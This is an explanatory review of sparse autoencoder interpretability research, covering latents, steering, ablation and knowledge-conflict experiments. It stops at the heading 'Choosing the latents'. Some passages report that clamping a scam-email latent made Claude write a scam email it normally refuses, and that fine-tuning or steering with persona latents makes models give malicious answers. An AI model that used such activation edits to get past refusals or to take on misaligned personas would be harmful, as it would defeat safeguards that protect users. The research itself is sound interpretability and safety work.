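# Functional features built from several sparse autoencoder activations, compared with single monosemantic features

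## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what is in dispute?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity with a few active units out of a very large number. The units are latents, though much of the literature calls them features. Many of them seem to have a plain meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that is active on discussions of neuroscience. Such findings make it natural to explain a model one latent at a time, giving each a single meaning.

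Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, suggested that a small set of latents, rather than a single one, can jointly encode what they call a functional feature, a property that determines what a model does rather than what a text is about. The feature they studied was whether a model uses what it learned in training or what the prompt says. The disagreement between this view and the single-latent view is easy to overstate, because several separate claims about single latents are usually made together.

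### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this running vector, computing something, and adding the result back in. The paper calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons contribute to it. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's entries by about a hundred to one.

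The individual entries of the stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically. The neurons inside the layers are better candidates for meaningful units, since each passes through its own non-linear function, but they are often hard to interpret too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one meaning is called monosemantic.

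The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature, in this older sense, is a property of the input.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one that compressed five features into two dimensions and then recovered them. When the features were dense, meaning that they were usually all present at once, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. But sparse features are rarely active together, which limits the interference, and a non-linear function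 can filter out much of what remains.

These were toy networks, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

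### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that a model does represent its features as directions in the residual stream, and that only a few are active on any token. Then it should be possible to recover them by looking for a large stock of directions, a few of which suffice to rebuild each vector. This is what an SAE does. Write $h$ for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

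$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that returns no negative numbers. Each of the $n$ positions in $z$ is a latent. The number $z_i$ is its activation value on this token, and the vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. In its basic form the training loss is

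$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

The squared error term favors a faithful reconstruction. The $L_1$ penalty grows with the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Halving every activation value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each direction at one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation value by the length of its direction before computing the penalty. Their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had between about one million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

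A small example with invented numbers may help. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me", in which an SAE might break up the vector at "me" into three latents: personal pronoun, indirect object and playing sports. Let the residual stream have only three entries. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0, 0) for the pronoun, (0, 1, 0) for the indirect object and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for sports, and let the activation values be 2, 1 and 0.5. Leaving out the offset, the reconstruction is

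$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0, 1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2,\ 1.3,\ 0.4)$$

If the true vector was (2.1, 1.2, 0.4), the SAE's reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.1, 0). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 3.5λ.

A real SAE has far more latents than the stream has entries, which means many different combinations of latents could rebuild the same vector. If we added a fourth latent with direction (0, 0, 1), the sports contribution could equally be 0.3 of "indirect object" plus 0.4 of the new latent. The penalty would then be 0.7λ instead of 0.5λ, so it favours the single sports latent. The loss doesn't measure what the latents mean or what the model later does with the vector. Bricken and colleagues note that the latents' effects on the model's output can therefore serve as a separate check on them.

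SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The original choice, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that ReLU lets false positives through, because the encoder's raw output for a latent is often low but still positive when the matching feature is absent. Lowering the offset removes these false positives but makes the SAE underestimate the feature whenever it is present. The $L_1$ penalty also shrinks every activation value towards zero.

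TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest raw outputs on each token and set the rest to zero. They need no penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. JumpReLU SAEs, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, have a learned threshold for each latent. A raw output below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents, regardless of how strongly they are active. For raw outputs of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, ReLU keeps four, TopK with $k = 3$ keeps three, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.6 keeps two.

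In tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs of the same sparsity, and the latents of both were about equally interpretable. Both designs are still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK, while Zhao and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but trained their own TopK SAEs for Llama 2 7B.

### Steering and ablation

Knowing where a latent is active gives only a correlation. To learn what it does, researchers edit the residual stream while the model runs and watch the output. Ablation removes a latent, or a set $S$ of latents, by subtracting what they contribute:

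$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

Steering changes the model's behaviour by pushing the stream along chosen decoder directions, in the simplest case $h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example above, ablating the sports latent turns (2.1, 1.2, 0.4) into (2.1, 0.9, 0), while steering towards sports with $\alpha = 2$ gives (2.1, 2.4, 2.0). Both edits also change the second entry, which is the direction of the indirect-object latent, because the two latents' directions are not at right angles. An edit to one latent therefore seldom affects only that latent. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists several uses of SAE steering, including changing when a model refuses a request, improving its learning from examples in the prompt, and controlling which knowledge it draws on.

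Simply changing $z$, decoding it, and replacing $h$ with the result would lose too much of the information in $h$. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their largest SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the vector reduced question-answering accuracy to nearly zero. Larger SAEs may not close the gap, because *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that part of the error stays constant as SAEs grow at a fixed sparsity.

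The remedy is to keep the original vector and add only the decoded change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure, which writes the stream as the reconstruction plus an error term, holds the error fixed, and sets the latent's activation to zero. In the example this gives (2, 1, 0) + (0.1, −0.1, 0), which is again (2.1, 0.9, 0). With either procedure, whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in the model, so a behaviour that survives an ablation may depend on other latents or on something no latent represents.

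### Knowledge conflicts

The function at the centre of the dispute is easiest to see when a question has two available answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "Who did US fight in world war 1?" A model that has learned the history answers Germany, but it may also be given a passage stating that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. The learned answer is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, while the answer in the passage is called contextual knowledge. When they contradict each other, there is a knowledge conflict, and the model may give either answer or a different one.

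Longpre and colleagues built such conflicts automatically. They took questions whose answer is a named person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting passage, usually with another answer of the same type. They counted how often a model gave the original answer, the substitute or neither. NQSwap, one of the two test sets Zhao and colleagues used, comes from this work.

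The design suits the study of functional features because the subject matter is the same whichever answer the model gives. The question is about the First World War, and Germany and Taiwan are both possible answers. An observer could use a latent for Germany or for wars to identify what the text is about, but not necessarily to predict whether the model will answer from the passage or from memory.

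### Three claims about single latents

When people say that SAE latents are monosemantic features, they may have any of the following in mind.

- One meaning: the latent responds to a single meaning, and is active when that meaning is present.
- One behaviour: changing the latent's activation value changes what the model does in one predictable way.
- One carrier: a given function of the model resides in a single latent, so that steering this latent alone produces the whole effect and ablating it alone abolishes it.

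The one-meaning claim is about inputs and is closest to the usual definition. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it as the requirement that each feature encode a single concept. The one-behaviour claim is about outputs and needs its own evidence, so Templeton and colleagues test the two claims separately, as "specificity" and "influence on behavior".

A latent can carry information about truth and still have little effect on a model's answer, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied Gemma 2 9B while it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They ranked latents by how closely their decoder directions align with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from the residual stream, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only two latents were in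 the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random latents. This is indirect evidence about labelled latents, because aligning with a probe is not quite the same as having a meaning.

The one-carrier claim is about where in the model a given function is found, whereas the other two are about what a given latent responds to or changes. Evidence about the meaning of individual latents cannot settle the one-carrier claim. Even a latent that reliably controls a behaviour need not be its only carrier, since other latents may produce the same behaviour when that one is removed.

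The set hypothesis contradicts only the one-carrier claim, that a single latent carries the whole function. Suppose that ten latents jointly determine whether the model answers Germany or Taiwan. Each may still respond to one meaning and push the answer in one consistent direction when steered. But no single latent would carry the choice, so steering one would produce only part of the effect, and ablating one would leave most of the function in place. Zhao and colleagues accept from earlier work that a single latent can capture a monosemantic feature, and they propose their own hypothesis in the next sentence. They also claim only that a set *can* be responsible for a functional feature, so a function that turned out to reside in one latent would not refute them unless that function were knowledge selection.

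Both accounts can be partly true, since one function may depend on a single latent and another on several. A function may also depend on a larger set of latents in which a few strong ones account for most of the effect. A larger SAE may split one latent into several narrower ones, in which case the number of latents that carry a function depends partly on the SAE's size.

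## What is the evidence that single features carry single meanings and control behaviour?

The most ambitious form of the single-feature account holds that everything a language model represents has its own direction in the model's activations, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. On this view, a large enough SAE would recover every such direction. Researchers could then explain any behaviour by naming the latents behind it, and check a model for dangerous tendencies by reading through a list of its latents. The evidence consists mostly of individual cases in which a latent has a clear meaning, a clear effect on behaviour, or both. Some of these cases are striking, and the set hypothesis has to be compatible with them.

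### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates several claims that the ambitious account combines. It calls a direction in a model's activations an atom, whether or not the direction means anything. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as atoms. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or the vast majority of them this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each atom stands for something a person can interpret in isolation. Smith thinks the weak hypothesis has good empirical support but the strong one is speculative. Finding many features that have their own direction does not rule out others that have none.

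Perhaps nobody holds the strong hypothesis in full, as Smith concedes, but some research plans depend on it. For example, checking every feature for safety would work only if every dangerous tendency had a corresponding feature.

Smith argues in part that "one meaning" is hard to define. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each latent would be easy to interpret, but the set would hide the six directions the model uses. Other variables may have no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a model had a latent for such a counter, someone who saw only the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it meant.

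Smith takes a deeper objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. In a sense it knows that the move is better, but it may have no component that represents the reason. Smith went further in a later comment, writing that the title should have described the strong hypothesis as wrong, at least in versions that include monosemanticity. Saying that a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it doesn't explain the understanding, because the same question then applies to the latent.

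These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could fail, but they don't include a language model feature for which it does fail. The chess program searches explicitly, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search inside a language model's weights. A functional set would be a more concrete candidate for a counterexample if the model uses the choice between memory and prompt as a variable but no single SAE latent represents it. Even this would not refute the strong hypothesis outright, because the model might represent the choice with a single direction that the SAE failed to learn.

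### Does a latent respond to one meaning?

Bricken and colleagues ran the first detailed tests on a one-layer transformer. Their SAE had 4,096 latents and took its input from the layer's neurons rather than from the residual stream. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, a hypothesis that is easy to test because a computer can recognise the script from its characters. They first tested specificity, or whether the script is present when the latent is active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation value was above 5.

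The latent did less well on sensitivity, which is whether it is active when Arabic script is present. In a sample of texts, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") five times, and each time another latent was active instead. The model's tokenizer also splits some Arabic characters in two. The original latent was active on the last part, and yet another latent was active on the first. Even so, over 40 million tokens, the original latent's activity correlated at 0.74 with a score for Arabic script. By contrast, only one latent was devoted to DNA sequences.

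To test the causal effect, Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, the model switched to Arabic script. An SAE for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91). No neuron matched the latent closely, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages. These results are good evidence that the latent has one meaning and one kind of effect. But several latents together represent Arabic, so even this clear example does not support the claim that one latent carries a whole function. Bricken and colleagues also chose examples that were easy to analyse, so the tests provide little evidence of how common such latents are.

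Abstract concepts have no character set to check against, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a text matched the proposed meaning of a latent from Claude 3 Sonnet. They collected roughly 1,000 activations for each latent. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent came from references to the bridge, and weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Sensitivity, or whether a latent activates whenever its concept appears, was harder to test because there is no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language they tried.

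*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's critique, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. It says that most of the time the bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about weak activations, because strong ones have the most influence on behaviour. The argument is solid for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation value. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues admit that it rests partly on conjecture.

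Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured whole layers instead of chosen examples. They used text with known categories, such as words labelled by part of speech, or news stories about world affairs, sport, business and science. For each category they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated the share of all listed units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% among the neurons of Google's Gemma 2 2B, about 18% among the latents of an SAE with 16,000 latents, and lower still for an SAE with 65,000.

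A unit on every list might nevertheless respond differently to each category, so they also devised a separability score. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activation values on category $i$ out of $k$, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

$D$ is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every category, and 1 if its activation value always identifies the category. In an invented example with two categories, a unit is either high or low, and it is high on 75% of the texts in one category and 25% of those in the other. Then $H(M) = 1$, each $H(f_i)$ is about 0.81, and $D$ is about 0.43.

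On the news stories, the average score was 0.366 for neurons, 0.650 for the smaller SAE and 0.709 for the larger one. The gain was much smaller on texts labelled by emotion, where the scores were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446. The measure probably favours SAEs in two ways. Any unit that is active on only one category receives a 1, and a latent that is rarely active may meet this condition by chance. The score also does not reflect differences within a category, so a latent that responded to two unrelated subjects in business news could still receive a 1.

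The same researchers then tried to make the models lose one category while keeping the others. One method, which weakens each activation according to how typical it is of the unwanted category, was more precise on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero was more precise on latents in only 19 of 40. If each latent had a single meaning, setting it to zero should have done little damage to other categories. Latents therefore come closer than neurons to having single meanings, but do not fully have them.

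### Clamping one latent

Templeton and colleagues tested what a latent does by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value while Claude 3 Sonnet runs. When they clamped the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also reported in its announcement of the work that the model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question. Another latent is active when the model reads a scam email. Claude normally refuses to write scam emails, but it wrote one when the researchers activated this latent strongly enough.

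A latent for errors in code shows the match between meaning and effect more clearly, because raising and lowering it had opposite effects. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it was also active on other coding mistakes such as division by zero. Setting the latent to three times its maximum activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

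A fourth latent is closer to a function in this report's sense. It is active on code that performs addition, including functions that add only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum and prompted the model for the return value of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function adds its inputs.

Setting a latent to several times its normal maximum shows what it can do, but not how much the model ordinarily relies on it. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent errors in code. When the model evaluated real addition code, the addition latent was one of the ten with the greatest estimated influence, so the other nine may also have mattered. The effect of changing a latent's value can also depend on the prompt. With one small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the faulty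 code correctly instead of just ignoring the fault.

### Known and unknown entities

A case much closer to knowledge selection is whether a model tries to answer from memory at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

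They then looked for latents that distinguish known from unknown entities at the last token of the entity's name. To find known-entity latents, they scored each latent by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. For unknown-entity latents, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and took the lowest of the four, so a latent that distinguished them only for films would score low. After excluding latents that were often active on random text, they kept the highest-scoring latent of each kind. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

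The steering test used 100 questions about unknown entities, which the chat version of the model sometimes declines to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly, and in one example the model made up facts about a non-existent player. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering with ten random latents. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

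The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline such questions. Chat training therefore seems to have used a direction that already existed. Some evidence suggests that the direction works by reducing how much certain attention heads attend to the entity. These heads, components that move information between tokens, normally copy facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. They attend less to unknown entities than to known ones, and steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to well-known entities.

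This is among the best evidence that one latent can control a model's behaviour across many subjects. The weight change is particularly important because it tests whether the direction is necessary for refusals as well as sufficient to cause them. But the evidence has limitations. Steering was a large intervention, with vectors about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Blocking a direction also removes part of any other latent whose direction overlaps with it. The two latents also had unequal effects, since one nearly guaranteed a refusal while the other made refusals only a little less common.

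### The toxic persona latent

A second function-like case comes from emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer and compared average activations before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers.

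They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most. For the promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength, allowing no more than 10% of the answers to become incoherent. This left ten latents. The one that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona latent, made the original model misaligned when they added its direction and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when they subtracted it.

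Each of the other nine latents could also produce significant misalignment in GPT-4o by itself and reduce it in the fine-tuned models, so the toxic persona latent is the strongest of several controls. Wang and colleagues steered with one latent at a time in this test, so we cannot tell from the results whether the ten overlap in their effects or each add something. The toxic persona latent ranked only tenth by how much its activation increased after fine-tuning.

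*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned. The researchers chose about 30 candidate latents per model, mostly by reading descriptions of what the latents respond to. About a fifth of the candidates could induce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a single latent that responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, well above the highest rate from fine-tuning.

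Most candidates had a much smaller effect. In the other three models, the average candidate reached between 2% and 5% at its best coherent setting. This was still far more than the average for 50 random latents per model, which was 0.2% or less even though they were also drawn from the latents that fine-tuning had shifted most. The descriptions therefore helped to predict which latents had causal effects, but a suitable description did not guarantee an effect.

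The successful latents had different effects. In Gemma 2 9B, three of them each produced misalignment in more than 30% of answers. On the same prompt, one led to fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. A single misalignment score hides these differences, so what looks like one function may be a family of behaviours with partly separate controls.

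Vetter and colleagues also subtracted the latents' directions from the fine-tuned models. Subtracting the worship latent reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1%, whichever bad advice had caused it. But subtracting the latents that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B did not consistently suppress it. So a latent can be enough to produce a behaviour without being what drives it in a given model.

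### AxBench and the dispute over steering

These successes came from long searches for latents that worked. A harder test is to start with a concept, take the latent whose label matches it, and see whether steering with that latent works. Wu and colleagues did this in January 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Steering with SAE latents scored far lower than asking the model to mention the concept, and also lower than several methods that need little compute to learn a steering direction from labelled examples.

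Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering results to the choice of latents. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it, but those texts may reveal little about its effect on the model's output. The paper distinguishes input latents, which detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which influence what the model writes next.

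Both of their measures use the 20 vocabulary tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 becomes. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Mild steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it at the right strength led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

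Few latents scored high on both measures. Input latents were common in early layers and output latents in late ones, while latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. This suggests a limit to the method, because the entity latents and the toxic persona latent come from middle layers and have effects, such as refusing or adopting a character, that cannot be reduced to a short list of words. A low output score therefore does not show that a latent has no influence on behaviour.

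When Arad and colleagues removed latents with low output scores, steering on AxBench improved greatly. The results below are for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn edits to its activations, and difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
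|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores are roughly three times the original ones, but filtering accounts for only part of the increase. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain had already appeared when the test was rerun without filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun may have scored higher because they drew different instructions, or because the language model's ratings are unstable. Filtering also removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for the other methods.

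In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) changed both the labels and the steering strength. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic, and looked for latents that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, steering with a single latent then performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It still performed worse than prompting, which also improved with the new labels, probably because the topics were simpler. When only the rating for including the concept was counted, steering nearly matched prompting.

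The later results contradict the original result less directly than their titles suggest. AxBench shows that a latent with a plausible label is often poor at controlling the concept in that label. The replies show that some latents are good controls when selected carefully, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts by finding latents that matched them well. Neither result establishes that every concept has a latent that can steer it.

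The two replies do disagree about how to find latents that steer well. Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to whether it will steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen included the output score in their selection, but dropping it made only a modest difference, and latents chosen by activity alone still steered better than random ones. The two teams probably reached different conclusions because they measured different things. An input score is high when a latent responds to particular words, as the "primary" latent does. A latent that stays active throughout a long post about baseball is more likely to track the topic, which can influence what the model writes next.

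## How does a set of activations steer a model between its memory and its context?

In the studies of entities, personas and concepts, researchers steered with one latent at a time, even when they had screened a thousand candidates. Zhao and colleagues built a method that changes many latents at once, called SpARE (Sparse Auto-Encoder-based Representation Engineering). Representation engineering means controlling a model through its internal activations. When a passage contradicts what the model has learned, SpARE turns some latents down and others up so that the model answers from memory or from the passage, whichever the user wants. The set hypothesis comes from the same paper, and SpARE's performance is the main evidence offered for it.

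### Task vectors

Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding about in-context learning as one reason to expect a few latents together to carry a function such as choosing between memory and context. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow", although the prompt never says that the task is to name colours.

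Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model condenses the examples into a single vector before it processes the new word. They ran each model on a set of examples followed by a dummy word, such as "Plum", and a final arrow, and copied that arrow's hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at a middle layer. Then they ran the model on a new word and an arrow, without any examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. The copied vector cannot depend on the new word, since it came from a prompt with the dummy word in its place, and the later layers cannot attend to the examples, since the second prompt has none.

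Across 18 simple tasks, including translating French words, forming plurals and naming capitals, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the copied vector, accuracy was 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues call the copied state a task vector. They also tested these vectors on prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts asking for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

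In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied the same phenomenon through attention heads. They gave GPT-J, an open 28-layer model, examples whose answers had been shuffled so that they no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads and called the result a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states on prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding an average of whole hidden states instead raised it to only 9.5%. The function vector worked best when added at early and middle layers and had little effect at late ones, so it seems to trigger a computation in later layers rather than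 supply the answer.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism behind task vectors "poorly understood" and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

These findings make it plausible that a hidden state carries a function and that editing the state can change the function, but they don't show how many SAE latents are needed to represent it. A task vector might point along the decoder direction of a single latent, or rebuilding it might take fifty. The function vector is a closer precedent for a set because several components jointly produce it, but those components are attention heads. The step from hidden states to small sets of latents is therefore a conjecture that needs support from SpARE's own results.

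### Two collections of conflicting passages

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on two data sets. One of them, NQSwap, uses the answer substitutions that Longpre and colleagues devised, which can produce odd passages, such as one in which Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. Human graders judged 84% of passages with such substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of the substituted passages and 91% of the originals.

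Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, created the other data set, Macnoise, because swapped names often clash with the surrounding text. If a passage says that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret but still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond", a reader could spot the forgery without knowing the facts. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of swapped passages. For Macnoise, they used GPT-4 to rewrite the evaluation passages and GPT-3.5 to rewrite the training passages. Each rewrite had to stay about the same length and still answer the question, but no longer support the true answer. A hand-checked sample of GPT-4's rewrites contained no mismatches. Almost half were local edits, about a fifth changed most of the passage, and some added sentences to justify the false answer.

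The rewritten passages also mislead models more than swapped names do. When 35% of the passages supplied to GPT-3.5 were false, its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 22.7% with swapped names and to 16.0% with rewritten passages. Zhao and colleagues' models show a similar pattern. For example, without steering, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 43% of the NQSwap questions and 69% of the Macnoise questions.

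Every test prompt begins with three solved examples whose passages agree with the model's memory. The examples show the answer format without indicating whether to answer from memory or from the passage.

### Choosing the latents

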